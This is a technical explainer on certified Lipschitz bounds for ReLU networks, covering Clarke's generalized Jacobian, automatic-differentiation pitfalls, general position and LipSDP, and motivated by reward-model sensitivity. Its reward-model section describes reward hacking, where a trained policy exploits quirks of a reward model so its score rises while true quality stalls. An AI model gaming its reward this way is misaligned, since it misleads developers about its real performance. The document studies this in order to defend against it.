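# Certified Lipschitz bounds for neural networks and the sensitivity of reward models

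## What a Lipschitz bound is and why reward models raise the question

The Lipschitz constant of a function, L, is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs are at most L times d apart. When a neural network has a small Lipschitz constant, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much. Much of the interest in the constant comes from work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

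A Lipschitz bound is a number at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. The bound is certified if it has been proved for every input in a stated region, not just tested on many inputs without finding a violation.

Such a proof would clearly be useful for reward models. A reward model is a network that gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system, which developers then train to raise the score. This training is in effect a long search for high-scoring outputs, so if some trivial edit adds a lot to the score, the search may well find it. Whether anyone can prove that no such edit exists is mostly a mathematical question, and researchers developed most of the relevant mathematics on far smaller networks.

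### The constant and its norms

To speak of distance between vectors one has to choose a norm, a rule that gives each vector a length. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest absolute entry. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, allow one norm α for inputs and another norm β for outputs, and define the constant of a function f over a region $\mathcal{X}$ as

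$$L^{(\alpha,\beta)}(f,\mathcal{X})=\sup\Big\{\frac{\|f(y)-f(x)\|_\beta}{\|y-x\|_\alpha}\;:\;x,y\in\mathcal{X},\ x\neq y\Big\}.$$

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that none of these ratios exceeds. The constant is global when $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole input space and local when $\mathcal{X}$ is only part of it, usually a small ball around one input. For example, f(x) = x² has no finite global constant, because the curve keeps getting steeper, but its local constant between −1 and 1 is 2.

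A reward model outputs a single number, which makes things easier. For a smooth function with one output, the constant over a convex region equals the largest size that the gradient (the vector of partial derivatives) reaches there. Size here means the dual norm,

$$\|g\|_{\alpha^*}=\sup_{\|v\|_\alpha\le 1} g^\top v ,$$

the fastest rate at which a function with gradient g can climb when the input moves at unit speed as α measures it. To see why, walk in a straight line from x to y. At each moment the output changes at the rate $g^\top v$, and Hölder's inequality caps that rate at $\|g\|_{\alpha^*}\|v\|_\alpha$. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other.

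Convexity matters because the straight walk between two points has to stay inside the region. Jordan and Dimakis state the formula for any open region, which is slightly too broad. A function equal to 0 on the interval (−2, −1) and to 1 on (1, 2) has zero gradient everywhere in its domain, yet its value changes from one interval to the other. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) adds the convexity condition. Balls and boxes are convex, so omitting the condition causes few problems in practice.

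A function's Lipschitz constant depends on the norm used to measure its input. For example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ has gradient (3, 4) everywhere, so its constant is 5 under ℓ2, 7 under ℓ∞, and 4 under ℓ1. The gap can widen with dimension. A function of 4,096 inputs whose partial derivatives all equal 1 has constant 64 under ℓ2 and 4,096 under ℓ∞. Readers therefore can't interpret a reported constant of 50 without knowing which norms it uses.

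### ReLU networks, pre-activations and gates

Most of the theory concerns feed-forward networks with the nonlinearity ReLU(t) = max(0, t), short for rectified linear unit. Such a network alternates matrix multiplications with ReLUs:

$$z_1=W_1x+b_1,\qquad z_{i+1}=W_{i+1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)+b_{i+1},\qquad f(x)=c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(z_d).$$

The matrices $W_i$ and the vectors $b_i$ and $c$ are the learned parameters, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The entries of the vectors $z_i$ are the pre-activations, the inputs to the neurons' ReLUs. A neuron is off and outputs 0 when its pre-activation is negative, and it is on and outputs the pre-activation unchanged when that is positive. The neuron's gate is the slope of the ReLU at its pre-activation. The gate is 0 when the neuron is off, 1 when it is on, and anything in [0, 1] when the pre-activation is exactly 0, where the ReLU has a kink.

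Gates make the gradient easy to write down. If $D_i$ is the diagonal matrix of the gates in layer i, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f(x)=W_1^\top D_1W_2^\top D_2\cdots W_d^\top D_d\,c .$$

The right-hand side depends on the input x only through the gates. As long as no gate switches, the gradient stays the same and the network is linear, so the whole network is made of linear pieces. The Lipschitz constant over a region is the slope of the steepest piece in it. With 60 neurons there are 2⁶⁰ possible gate patterns, about a billion billion. Most of them may never occur for any input, but it is hard to work out which ones do, and nearly every method for bounding the constant avoids listing them.

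Definitions of "local" vary a little between papers. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) fixes one of the two points at a nominal input and varies only the other. For a single ReLU with a nominal input of −0.5 and moves of at most 1 in either direction, the ratio of output change to input distance is largest when the second point is at 0.5. The output has then risen by 0.5 over a distance of 1, so the constant is 0.5. If both points can vary over the same interval, both can be positive, where the ratio is 1. A bound for the two-point version also covers the one-point version, but a bound for the one-point version may not cover the two-point version. From here on, "local" refers to the two-point version.

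### Exact values, bounds and estimates

Papers report four different things as the Lipschitz constant of a network, one of which is the exact value. Jordan and Dimakis compute it for small ReLU networks by turning the search over gate patterns into a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. The running time can grow exponentially with network size.

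Methods for computing a certified upper bound replace some hard step of the calculation with an easier one that can raise the result but never lower it. A method is sound if its answer never falls below the true constant. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since infinity is a sound bound for every network, so researchers look for sound bounds that are also close to the true constant.

Sampling gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. One computes the gradient at many random points in the region and keeps the largest dual norm. This is a lower bound because, near the point where that norm occurs, some pairs of inputs have a ratio of output change to input distance arbitrarily close to it. Sampling doesn't give an upper bound, so the constant could be much larger.

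Heuristic estimates use statistics to try to close that gap. The best-known is CLEVER, introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It also samples gradient norms, but then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to extrapolate from a manageable number of samples to the true maximum. The estimate can be too low or too high. When Jordan and Dimakis checked CLEVER against exact values, its estimates were on average 37 percent too low on networks that told handwritten 1s from 7s, and 28 percent too high on networks trained on synthetic data.

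A Lipschitz guarantee states that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\|x-y\|$ for every pair of inputs in the region. Only an exact value of the Lipschitz constant or a certified upper bound on it can support this guarantee. If $L is larger than the true constant, the inequality still holds but is weaker. If $L$ is smaller, some pair of inputs violates it. Random sampling may have almost no chance of finding that pair, while an attacker or an optimizer searches for exactly such pairs.

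Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample passes the input through a staircase function before an ordinary, sensitive network. The staircase has flat steps joined by narrow, steep ramps, and with 255 steps per unit it only rounds the input to the precision of a typical digital image. Suppose the ramps take up a millionth of the input range. The staircase then has slope one million on the ramps and zero elsewhere, and a thousand random samples will all land on flat parts about 99.9 percent of the time. Every sampled gradient is then zero, so the estimate is the same as for a constant function, even though the function is extremely sensitive on the ramps.

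Sampling is still useful alongside a proof. If sampling gives a value of 40 and the certified bound is 50, the Lipschitz constant lies between 40 and 50. A sampled value above the certified bound means there is a mistake in the proof or the code.

### Reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on goals that nobody had written as a formula. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one in each pair. A network learned a reward that accounted for their choices, and the agent trained on that reward. People continued comparing clips while the agent trained, partly to stop it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

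The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), it sets the probability that a person prefers the first to

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

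Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices likely by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over pairs in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. The difference between the two scores is the margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a predicted probability of 50 percent that a person prefers $y_w$, a margin of 1 to 73 percent, and a margin of 3 to about 95 percent. Doubling every score doubles the Lipschitz constant without changing any ranking, so a reward model's Lipschitz constant is meaningful only relative to the size of its margins.

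For language models the usual design is a large transformer with a very small addition. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how its team took a language model, removed the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next token, and put in its place a projection to one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still gives this as the default, and so does *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The transformer reads prompt and response, and a linear head turns its last hidden state h(x, y), the vector at the final token, into the score $r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y)+b$. (There are also generative reward models, which, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, write a critique first and then a score. Their score depends on generated text, and the definition of a Lipschitz constant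 does not carry over to them directly.)

The linear head is the only part of this design whose Lipschitz constant is easy to compute. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the length of w. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured that length after training four models of one to three billion parameters and found it close to 1 each time, about where it had started. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses did grow during training. The difficulty is therefore entirely in bounding the Lipschitz constant of the transformer, h.

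Lipschitz bounds are easier to apply to reward models for control tasks. These models score a state s and an action a, and the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the sum of r(s, a) over a stretch of behaviour. *PrefMoE* (2026) still uses this set-up. The network can be small. For their simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues used two layers of 64 units each, with leaky ReLUs, which have a small nonzero slope for negative inputs. That is about twice as many neurons as in the networks on which Jordan and Dimakis compared their exact method with other methods. Positions and velocities are also real numbers, so "a small change to the input" has a clear meaning, which it lacks for a sentence.

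Sensitivity matters because a policy (the language model or robot controller in training) learns to maximize the reward model's score. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the reward model scores one much higher because of a formatting detail. The policy first produces that detail by chance, but each update makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, until the detail appears everywhere and the answers are no better. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the general pattern, called reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often consists of climbing sharp peaks in the score. They assume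 that the true reward is Lipschitz with constant L, so two responses within distance δ differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If their scores differ by more than K, and K exceeds Lδ, the errors in the two scores must add up to more than K − Lδ. Sharp peaks don't explain all reward hacking, and Ackermann and colleagues leave open the case where the score is wrong over a wide, flat region. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find poor responses that score highly and are unlike anything in the training data, and it found them even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

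### Two networks to check by hand

Two very small networks are enough to show most of what can go right or wrong in a calculation of the constant:

$$A(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad B(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Networks A and B each have one input, one output and two hidden neurons, with pre-activations x and −x. They differ only in the sign of the second neuron's output weight, so A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and B computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). When x is positive or zero, ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so both networks output x. When x is negative, ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so A outputs −x and B outputs x. Therefore A(x) = |x| and B(x) = x.

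Both A and B have Lipschitz constant 1. For B, |B(x) − B(y)| = |x − y| for every pair. For A, the triangle inequality gives ||x| − |y|| ≤ |x − y|, so the constant is at most 1, and the pair 0 and 1 attains this bound. The constant is the same in every ℓp norm, because with one input and one output these norms all reduce to the absolute value.

A quick certified bound on each network's Lipschitz constant is valid but twice the true value. It follows from two standard rules that Luo and colleagues list: the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, and the constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants. ReLU and sign flips each have constant 1, so each of a network's two terms has constant at most 1, and the network has constant at most 2.

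The factor of two comes from letting the gates of the two neurons, g₁ and g₂, vary independently. The slope of A is g₁ − g₂, which stays in the correct range of −1 to 1 even if each gate can take any value in [0, 1]. The slope of B is g₁ + g₂, which would reach 2 if both neurons were fully on. Away from zero that never happens, because x and −x cannot both be positive. At x = 0, however, both pre-activations are zero and each gate may be anything from 0 to 1, so the chain rule can return any number from 0 to 2, even though the slope of B is 1 everywhere. Clarke's generalized Jacobian, a more careful notion of derivative, excludes these false slopes because it is built only from the slopes the function has nearby.

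## Generalized Jacobians: derivatives for networks with kinks

The rule that a function's Lipschitz constant equals its largest gradient norm requires a gradient at every point, but a ReLU network can lack one at its kinks. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function on an open region of $\mathbb{R}^d$ has a derivative everywhere except on a set of measure zero, which is a set with zero volume (area if $d = 2$, length if $d = 1$). The function therefore has a derivative at a randomly drawn point of the region with probability one.

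In the 1970s, Frank Clarke extended the derivative to points where a function has a kink. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) credits his 1975 paper with laying the foundation of nonsmooth analysis, the calculus of functions with kinks. In *On the Inverse Function Theorem* (1976), he then worked out when a function that may have kinks has a Lipschitz inverse.

### Clarke's definition

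The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives, with one row for each output. For a network with a single output it is just the gradient written as a row. Clarke's generalized Jacobian is a set of such matrices:

$$\partial f(x)=\operatorname{conv}\Big\{\lim_{k\to\infty}J_f(x_k)\;:\;x_k\to x,\ f\text{ differentiable at every }x_k\Big\}.$$

Here conv is the convex hull, which adds every weighted average of the matrices in the braces. The set therefore contains the slopes that occur arbitrarily close to x and everything between them. Away from the kinks of a ReLU network, the set contains only the ordinary Jacobian.

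ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its generalized Jacobian at zero is the interval [0, 1]. This is why a gate may take any value in [0, 1] at the kink. Network A, which computes |x|, has slopes −1 and 1 on the two sides, so its generalized Jacobian there is [−1, 1]. Network B has slope 1 on both sides, so its set is {1}, even though both of its neurons have kinks at zero.

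*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) also introduces the idea geometrically for ReLU, where [0, 1] is the set of slopes λ for which the line λx never rises above the function. This description works only for convex functions. For example, Clarke's set for −|x| at zero is [−1, 1], but no line through the origin stays below −|x|.

With several inputs, the generalized Jacobian can't be assembled one coordinate at a time. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians* that the combined one-variable sets need neither contain the generalized Jacobian nor lie inside it. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂| is zero on both axes, so both one-variable derivatives at the origin are zero. A slope bound computed from these derivatives would be 0, which is too low, because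 f equals −2x₂ wherever x₁ > |x₂| and so has gradients of length 2 arbitrarily close to the origin.

### From Jacobians to the Lipschitz constant

Jordan and Dimakis use Clarke's set to extend the gradient formula to Lipschitz functions that have kinks and any number of outputs. For an open region $\mathcal{X}$ their theorem is

$$L^{(\alpha,\beta)}(f,\mathcal{X})=\sup_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \sup_{J\in\partial f(x)}\|J\|_{\alpha,\beta},\qquad \|J\|_{\alpha,\beta}=\sup_{\|v\|_\alpha\le1}\|Jv\|_\beta .$$

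The operator norm $\|J\|_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the maximum speed of the output when the input moves at unit speed. With one output, it reduces to the dual norm of the gradient. On the interval (−1, 1), the generalized Jacobian of A is {−1} to the left of zero, [−1, 1] at zero and {1} to the right. The largest absolute value in these sets is 1, which is A's Lipschitz constant. The generalized Jacobian of B is {1} throughout the interval.

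One half of the proof shows that, at any point where the network is differentiable, the norm of the Jacobian is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Sampling relies on the same argument.

For the other half, walk from x to y in a straight line. The function is Lipschitz along the walk, so its total change is the integral of its rate of change, and isolated kinks contribute nothing to an integral. The awkward case is a walk that runs along a kink the whole way. The function |x₁|, for instance, has no derivative anywhere on the line x₁ = 0, and Rademacher's theorem permits this because a line has no area. The remedy is to shift the whole walk slightly sideways. Almost every parallel walk meets the bad set in zero length, and by continuity the values at its ends barely change. (Jordan and Dimakis shift a single point instead. They choose that point to suit one step length and then let the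 step shrink while the point stays put, which is a gap in the argument, but shifting the whole walk closes it.)

The walk also shows where the theorem needs a convex region. On the intervals (−2, −1) and (1, 2), the earlier example of a function with zero gradient and two different values agrees with the ReLU network

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{x+1}{2}\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tfrac{x-1}{2}\big),$$

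which climbs from 0 to 1 in the gap between them. For the two intervals the formula gives 0, but a point just left of −1 and a point just right of 1 differ in value by 1 at a distance barely above 2, which makes the true constant 1/2. Jordan and Dimakis's proof goes wrong in one line, where they replace the largest rate of change along the segment from x to y by the largest rate in $\mathcal{X}$ without requiring the segment to stay in $\mathcal{X}$. A region in one piece isn't enough either. On a C-shaped region a function can climb gently from one tip to the other even though the tips nearly touch.

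Later papers repeat the statement for open regions, apparently without harm. Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, apply it to a box, which is convex. Laurel and colleagues enclose the region in a box and bound the Jacobians over the whole box, so their bound holds for a region of any shape. More generally, the supremum over the convex hull of a nonconvex region gives a sound bound, though it may be larger than necessary.

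The region must also be open, for a different reason. On the line x₁ = x₂, the function x₁ − x₂ is constant, so its Lipschitz constant there is 0, but the formula gives √2, the ℓ2 length of the gradient (1, −1). The gradient is perpendicular to the line, and no two points on the line differ in that direction.

Points without a derivative need no separate treatment in the supremum. As Bhowmick and colleagues point out, a norm is convex, so the norm of a weighted average of matrices is at most the largest of their norms. The largest norm in a convex hull therefore occurs at one of its corners, which are limits of ordinary Jacobians at nearby points. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) at the origin, the generalized Jacobian is the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its largest ℓ1 norm is 2, at (1, 1), which is the ordinary gradient whenever both inputs are positive.

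We cannot drop Clarke's sets and look only at points where the network has a derivative, because algorithms work with the gates of individual neurons, and a neuron can be at its kink where the network as a whole has none. For example, B has a derivative at zero, so this restriction would not exclude zero.

### The chain rule with kinks

The ordinary chain rule multiplies the Jacobians of the layers. When layers have kinks, each Jacobian becomes a set of matrices, so there is a set of possible products. Clarke proved that the convex hull of these products contains the generalized Jacobian of the whole composition, though it may also contain other matrices. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework* describes this inclusion as crucial for proving several certification methods sound. A number that bounds the norm of every product also bounds the norm of every matrix in the generalized Jacobian, though the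 bound may not be exact.

Sums behave the same way. The generalized Jacobian at zero is [0, 1] for ReLU(x) and [−1, 0] for ReLU(−x). Adding these intervals gives the correct result for A, [−1, 1]. Subtracting them for B gives the range [0, 2] found earlier instead of {1}, because the arithmetic can combine the slope of ReLU(x) to the right of zero with the slope of ReLU(−x) to the left. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work in optimization, gives a similar example with two absolute values, where the formal rule can use slope 1 for one and −1 for the other, giving a difference of 2.

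If the outer function is smooth, the chain rule is an equality. *Bi-ZOL* (2026) includes a short proof. The classical chain rule applies at points near x where the inner function is differentiable. As those points approach x, the outer function's derivative converges to a single value, so only the inner Jacobians can have several limits. A fixed affine map then takes each inner limit to an outer one, and affine maps take convex hulls to convex hulls. A reward model's linear head is smooth, so multiplying by it adds no false slopes, and the generalized gradient of the score $w^\top h$ consists exactly of the products $w^\top V$ with V in the generalized Jacobian of h. The same holds when a sigmoid converts a score difference into a preference probability.

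Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients during training, applies the chain rule to a single number at each step, whereas the theory uses a set. The deep-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use slope 0 for a ReLU at its kink. For B this gives 0 + 0 = 0, but the true set is {1}. Jordan and Dimakis give the example of the identity function written as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 at zero.

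| Function | Slopes next to 0 | Generalized Jacobian at 0 | Chain rule, any gates in [0, 1] | Chain rule, both gates 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A(x) | −1 and 1 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 0 |
| B(x) | 1 | {1} | [0, 2] | 0 |
| 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | {1} | [0, 2] | 2 |

B and the example from Jordan and Dimakis are the same function, so the computed derivative depends on how the programmer wrote it. Sherman, Michel and Carbin (2020), in *λ_S*, found the same fault in max(x, 0) + min(0, x), another way to write the identity, for which PyTorch also returned a derivative of 2 at zero. Their language represents the slope of ReLU at zero as the interval [0, 1], which is less convenient but correct.

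A wrong slope can cause errors whether it is too low or too high. A slope of 0 understates B's sensitivity. A slope of 2 makes sampling unreliable, because a gradient norm is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant only if the gradient is correct, and here the supposed bound would be twice the constant. A random sample has probability zero of landing exactly on zero, but people also evaluate networks at chosen inputs, and the all-zero vector is a natural choice.

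Bolte and Pauwels introduced conservative gradients to describe what such software computes. These are a looser kind of set-valued derivative that obeys the chain rule under composition. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) explains that the convex hull of a conservative gradient always contains Clarke's set. For B, this hull is the interval [0, 2]. Bounding every element of the set therefore gives a sound Lipschitz bound, but measuring only the element that a library returns does not.

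Another option is to repair the calculation itself by choosing gates that some nearby input actually produces. If B's input moves slightly in either direction, exactly one neuron is on, so the slope comes out as 1. Jordan and Dimakis cite a randomized algorithm by Kakade and Lee (2018) that returns an element of the generalized Jacobian with probability one.

### General position

Jordan and Dimakis's main answer is a condition called general position, which rules out false slopes. A neuron's kernel is the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is exactly zero. In the first layer a kernel is usually a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs), and in deeper layers it bends wherever it crosses the kernel of an earlier neuron. A network with d inputs is in general position if, for every group of k neurons, the intersection of their kernels is a finite union of polytopes (flat-sided pieces)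 of dimension d − k. With two inputs, this means that each kernel is a straight or bent line, two kernels meet only at isolated points, and no three meet at the same point.

The theorem is that, for a network in general position, the set of values the chain rule can return at any input is exactly the generalized Jacobian there. The proof counts linear pieces. Suppose k neurons are at their kinks at some input. If we add these neurons one at a time, starting from the earliest layer, each new neuron's kernel cuts every piece around that input in two. So 2ᵏ pieces meet there, one for each combination of the k neurons being on or off. Every combination of gates from {0, 1} therefore gives the gradient of an actual piece, and gates strictly between 0 and 1 give averages of those gradients.

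The set of chain-rule products can be smaller than Clarke's generalized Jacobian. For ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 2ReLU(x₁)), the chain rule at the origin gives the gradients (g₁ − 2g₁g₂, g₂), where the gates g₁ and g₂ each range from 0 to 1. Setting the gates to 0 or 1 gives (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which are the gradients of the four linear pieces around the origin. Clarke's set also contains (½, ½), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1). No choice of gates gives that point, because when g₂ = ½ the first entry is 0 for every g₁. Jordan and Dimakis show that every product is an average of actual gradients, so the products all lie inside the generalized Jacobian. The two sets have the same corners and therefore the same largest norm, so the formula for the Lipschitz constant still holds.

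B is not in general position. With one input, two kernels should not meet, because their intersection should have dimension 1 − 2 = −1, but both of B's kernels are the point zero. Both neurons are at their kinks there, yet only two linear pieces meet instead of four. No piece has both neurons on or both off, and these two combinations produce the false slopes 2 and 0. A has the same two kernels, so it also fails the condition, but its chain rule is exact. General position is sufficient for an exact chain rule but not necessary.

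Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, for a fixed architecture, the weights and biases that violate this condition form a set of measure zero, so almost all networks satisfy it. They prove this by adding neurons one at a time. A new neuron violates the condition only if its kernel contains one of finitely many existing intersections, and almost any change to its bias moves the kernel off them.

If we replace ReLU(−x) in B with ReLU(−x + 0.1), both neurons are on between 0 and 0.1, and the network has slope 2 there. If we use ReLU(−x − 0.1) instead, both are off between −0.1 and 0, and the slope there is 0. Even a tiny upward shift, which barely changes the function, doubles its Lipschitz constant. The false slopes of B are therefore true slopes of networks with almost the same weights. A bound of 2 is loose for B, but a bound that stayed near 1 for every network close to B would be wrong for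 some of them.

The condition holds for almost all weights, but it can also fail when the weights have a special structure. If a network has no biases, every first-layer kernel passes through the origin, so the condition fails whenever the first layer has more neurons than the network has inputs. It also fails for designs that deliberately pair a neuron with its mirror image, as A and B do. Moreover, the theorem concerns real-valued weights, while computers store weights from a finite set of numbers, which has measure zero. Anyone who needs an exact value should therefore check the condition for their particular network.

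Exact solvers depend on general position. LipMIP, Jordan and Dimakis's mixed-integer method, allows either gate value at a kink, so on B it could place the input at zero, turn both neurons on and return 2. Jordan and Dimakis note that without general position, the computed optimum can exceed the true largest gradient norm but cannot fall below it. The result is then no longer exact, but it is still a certified upper bound.

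### Max-pooling and leaky ReLU

Max-pooling, common in image networks, outputs the largest of a group of numbers. It can be written with ReLUs using the identity max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), which Jordan and Dimakis also use to encode the ℓ∞ norm in their solver. Applying the identity repeatedly handles larger groups. When x and y are equal, the chain rule gives the gradients (1 − g, g) for g between 0 and 1. These form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is exactly Clarke's set.

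Networks often pool the outputs of ReLUs, and then the "almost all" theorem no longer applies. Max-pooling ReLU(u) and ReLU(v) gives ReLU(u) + ReLU(ReLU(v) − ReLU(u)). Wherever u and v are both negative, the outer pre-activation is zero, so its kernel can fill a whole region of inputs. A small change to the learned weights won't remove that region, because the weights 1 and −1 inside the pooling step are fixed. The derivative is still correct inside the region, because the gates of u and v are 0 and the outer gate's value therefore has no effect. Because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, pooling before applying the ReLU gives the same output, and it doesn't create the region. Ties can still cause problems when pooling is one step in a longer computation. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024), which uses max-pooling as its case study, cautions that the set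 of values backpropagation can return may differ from Clarke's.

The theory also covers leaky ReLUs, which Christiano and colleagues used in their reward models for simulated robots. A leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs equals a·t + (1 − a)ReLU(t), so its gates run from a to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. The chain rule can still return false slopes. If B used leaky ReLUs with a = 0.01, its true slope would be 1.01 everywhere, but the chain rule at zero could return anything from 0.02 to 2.

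## Global bounds from layer norms and semidefinite programs

A global Lipschitz bound must cover every combination of gates the network can produce. The oldest method uses only the norm of each weight matrix. Semidefinite programming also uses the fact that a ReLU's gate lies between 0 and 1, which can make the bound much tighter but much slower to compute. Inputs and outputs are measured in the ℓ2 norm unless another norm is named.

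### The product bound

The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a matrix, its largest singular value, is the most by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and a diagonal matrix of gates never lengthens anything. Applied to the chain rule, these two facts give

$$\|\nabla f(x)\|_2=\|W_1^\top D_1W_2^\top D_2\cdots W_d^\top D_d\,c\|_2\;\le\;\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_d\|_2\,\|c\|_2 .$$

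The right-hand side is the product bound. It doesn't depend on x or on the gates, so it holds everywhere, including at kinks. It takes moments to compute, even for large networks. Work on adversarial examples used it in 2013.

Networks A and B both have first-layer weights (1, −1). The output weights are (1, 1) for A and (1, −1) for B. Each of these vectors has length √2, so the product of the layer norms is 2 for both networks, while their true Lipschitz constant is 1.

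The product bound is too large by a factor of two for both networks, but for different reasons. A matrix reaches its spectral norm only for inputs in a particular direction, so the product bound is exact only if each layer's most stretched output points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In A, the first layer turns a change d in the input into the pair (d, −d), and the output weights (1, 1) add that pair up to zero. The layers are as badly aligned as they can be, and the product bound doesn't account for this. In B, the output weights (1, −1) turn the same pair into 2d, so the layers are perfectly aligned. The bound is still too large because it also doesn't account for the gates, and B's two neurons are never both on for the same x ≠ 0.

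These losses can be very large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, z is always 0 and the true constant is 0, but the product bound is a million. In deep networks the excess multiplies from layer to layer. The paper cites gaps ranging from a factor of a hundred to more than 10²⁰.

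### LipSDP for one hidden layer

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method called LipSDP that takes the alignment of the layers into account and uses some information about the gates. It starts from a property of the activation function. Between any two points, the graph of ReLU rises with an average slope between 0 and 1. If a neuron's pre-activation changes by u and its output by v, then v = su for some s in [0, 1], and therefore

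$$v\,(u-v)=s(1-s)\,u^2\ge 0 .$$

This inequality is a quadratic constraint. It contains everything the slope restriction says about u and v, without the division.

Now take two inputs that differ by Δx. In a network with one hidden layer, the pre-activations change by u = W₁Δx, because the biases cancel in the difference, and the output changes by $c^\top v$. The goal is the smallest ρ for which $(c^\top v)^2\le\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$ whenever the quadratic constraints hold. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier $t_i\ge 0$ and looks for a ρ such that

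$$(c^\top v)^2-\rho\|\Delta x\|^2+2\sum_i t_i\,v_i(u_i-v_i)\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for all }\Delta x\text{ and all }v .$$

For changes that occur in the network, the sum cannot be negative, so the remaining part cannot be positive. This is the inequality we want, so √ρ is a certified bound on the Lipschitz constant.

The left-hand side is quadratic in Δx and v, so it is never positive exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no positive eigenvalue (⪯ 0 in symbols):

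$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{bmatrix}-\rho I & W_1^\top T\\ T W_1 & -2T+cc^\top\end{bmatrix}\preceq 0,\qquad T=\mathrm{diag}(t_1,\dots,t_n).$$

This matrix is linear in the unknowns ρ and T, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve to its global minimum. Any T that satisfies the inequality gives a sound bound, and the best T gives the tightest one this method can prove. For activations with slopes between α and β, such as tanh and leaky ReLU, the constraint becomes (v − αu)(βu − v) ≥ 0.

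Both one-line networks are small enough to solve by hand with a single multiplier, T = tI. If the input changes by d, the pre-activations change by d and −d. Write s = v₁ + v₂ and r = v₁ − v₂. The output of A changes by s, so the condition is

$$(1-t)\,s^2-t\,(r-d)^2+(t-\rho)\,d^2\le 0\quad\text{for all }s,r,d .$$

This requires t ≥ 1 and ρ ≥ t. The smallest possible ρ is 1, at t = 1, so LipSDP gives a bound of 1 for A, which is exact.

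The output of B changes by r, and the condition becomes

$$-t\,s^2-(t-1)\,r^2+2t\,dr-\rho\,d^2\le 0 .$$

The worst r is td/(t − 1), which gives ρ ≥ t²/(t − 1). That expression is smallest at t = 2, where it equals 4, so the bound for B is 2.

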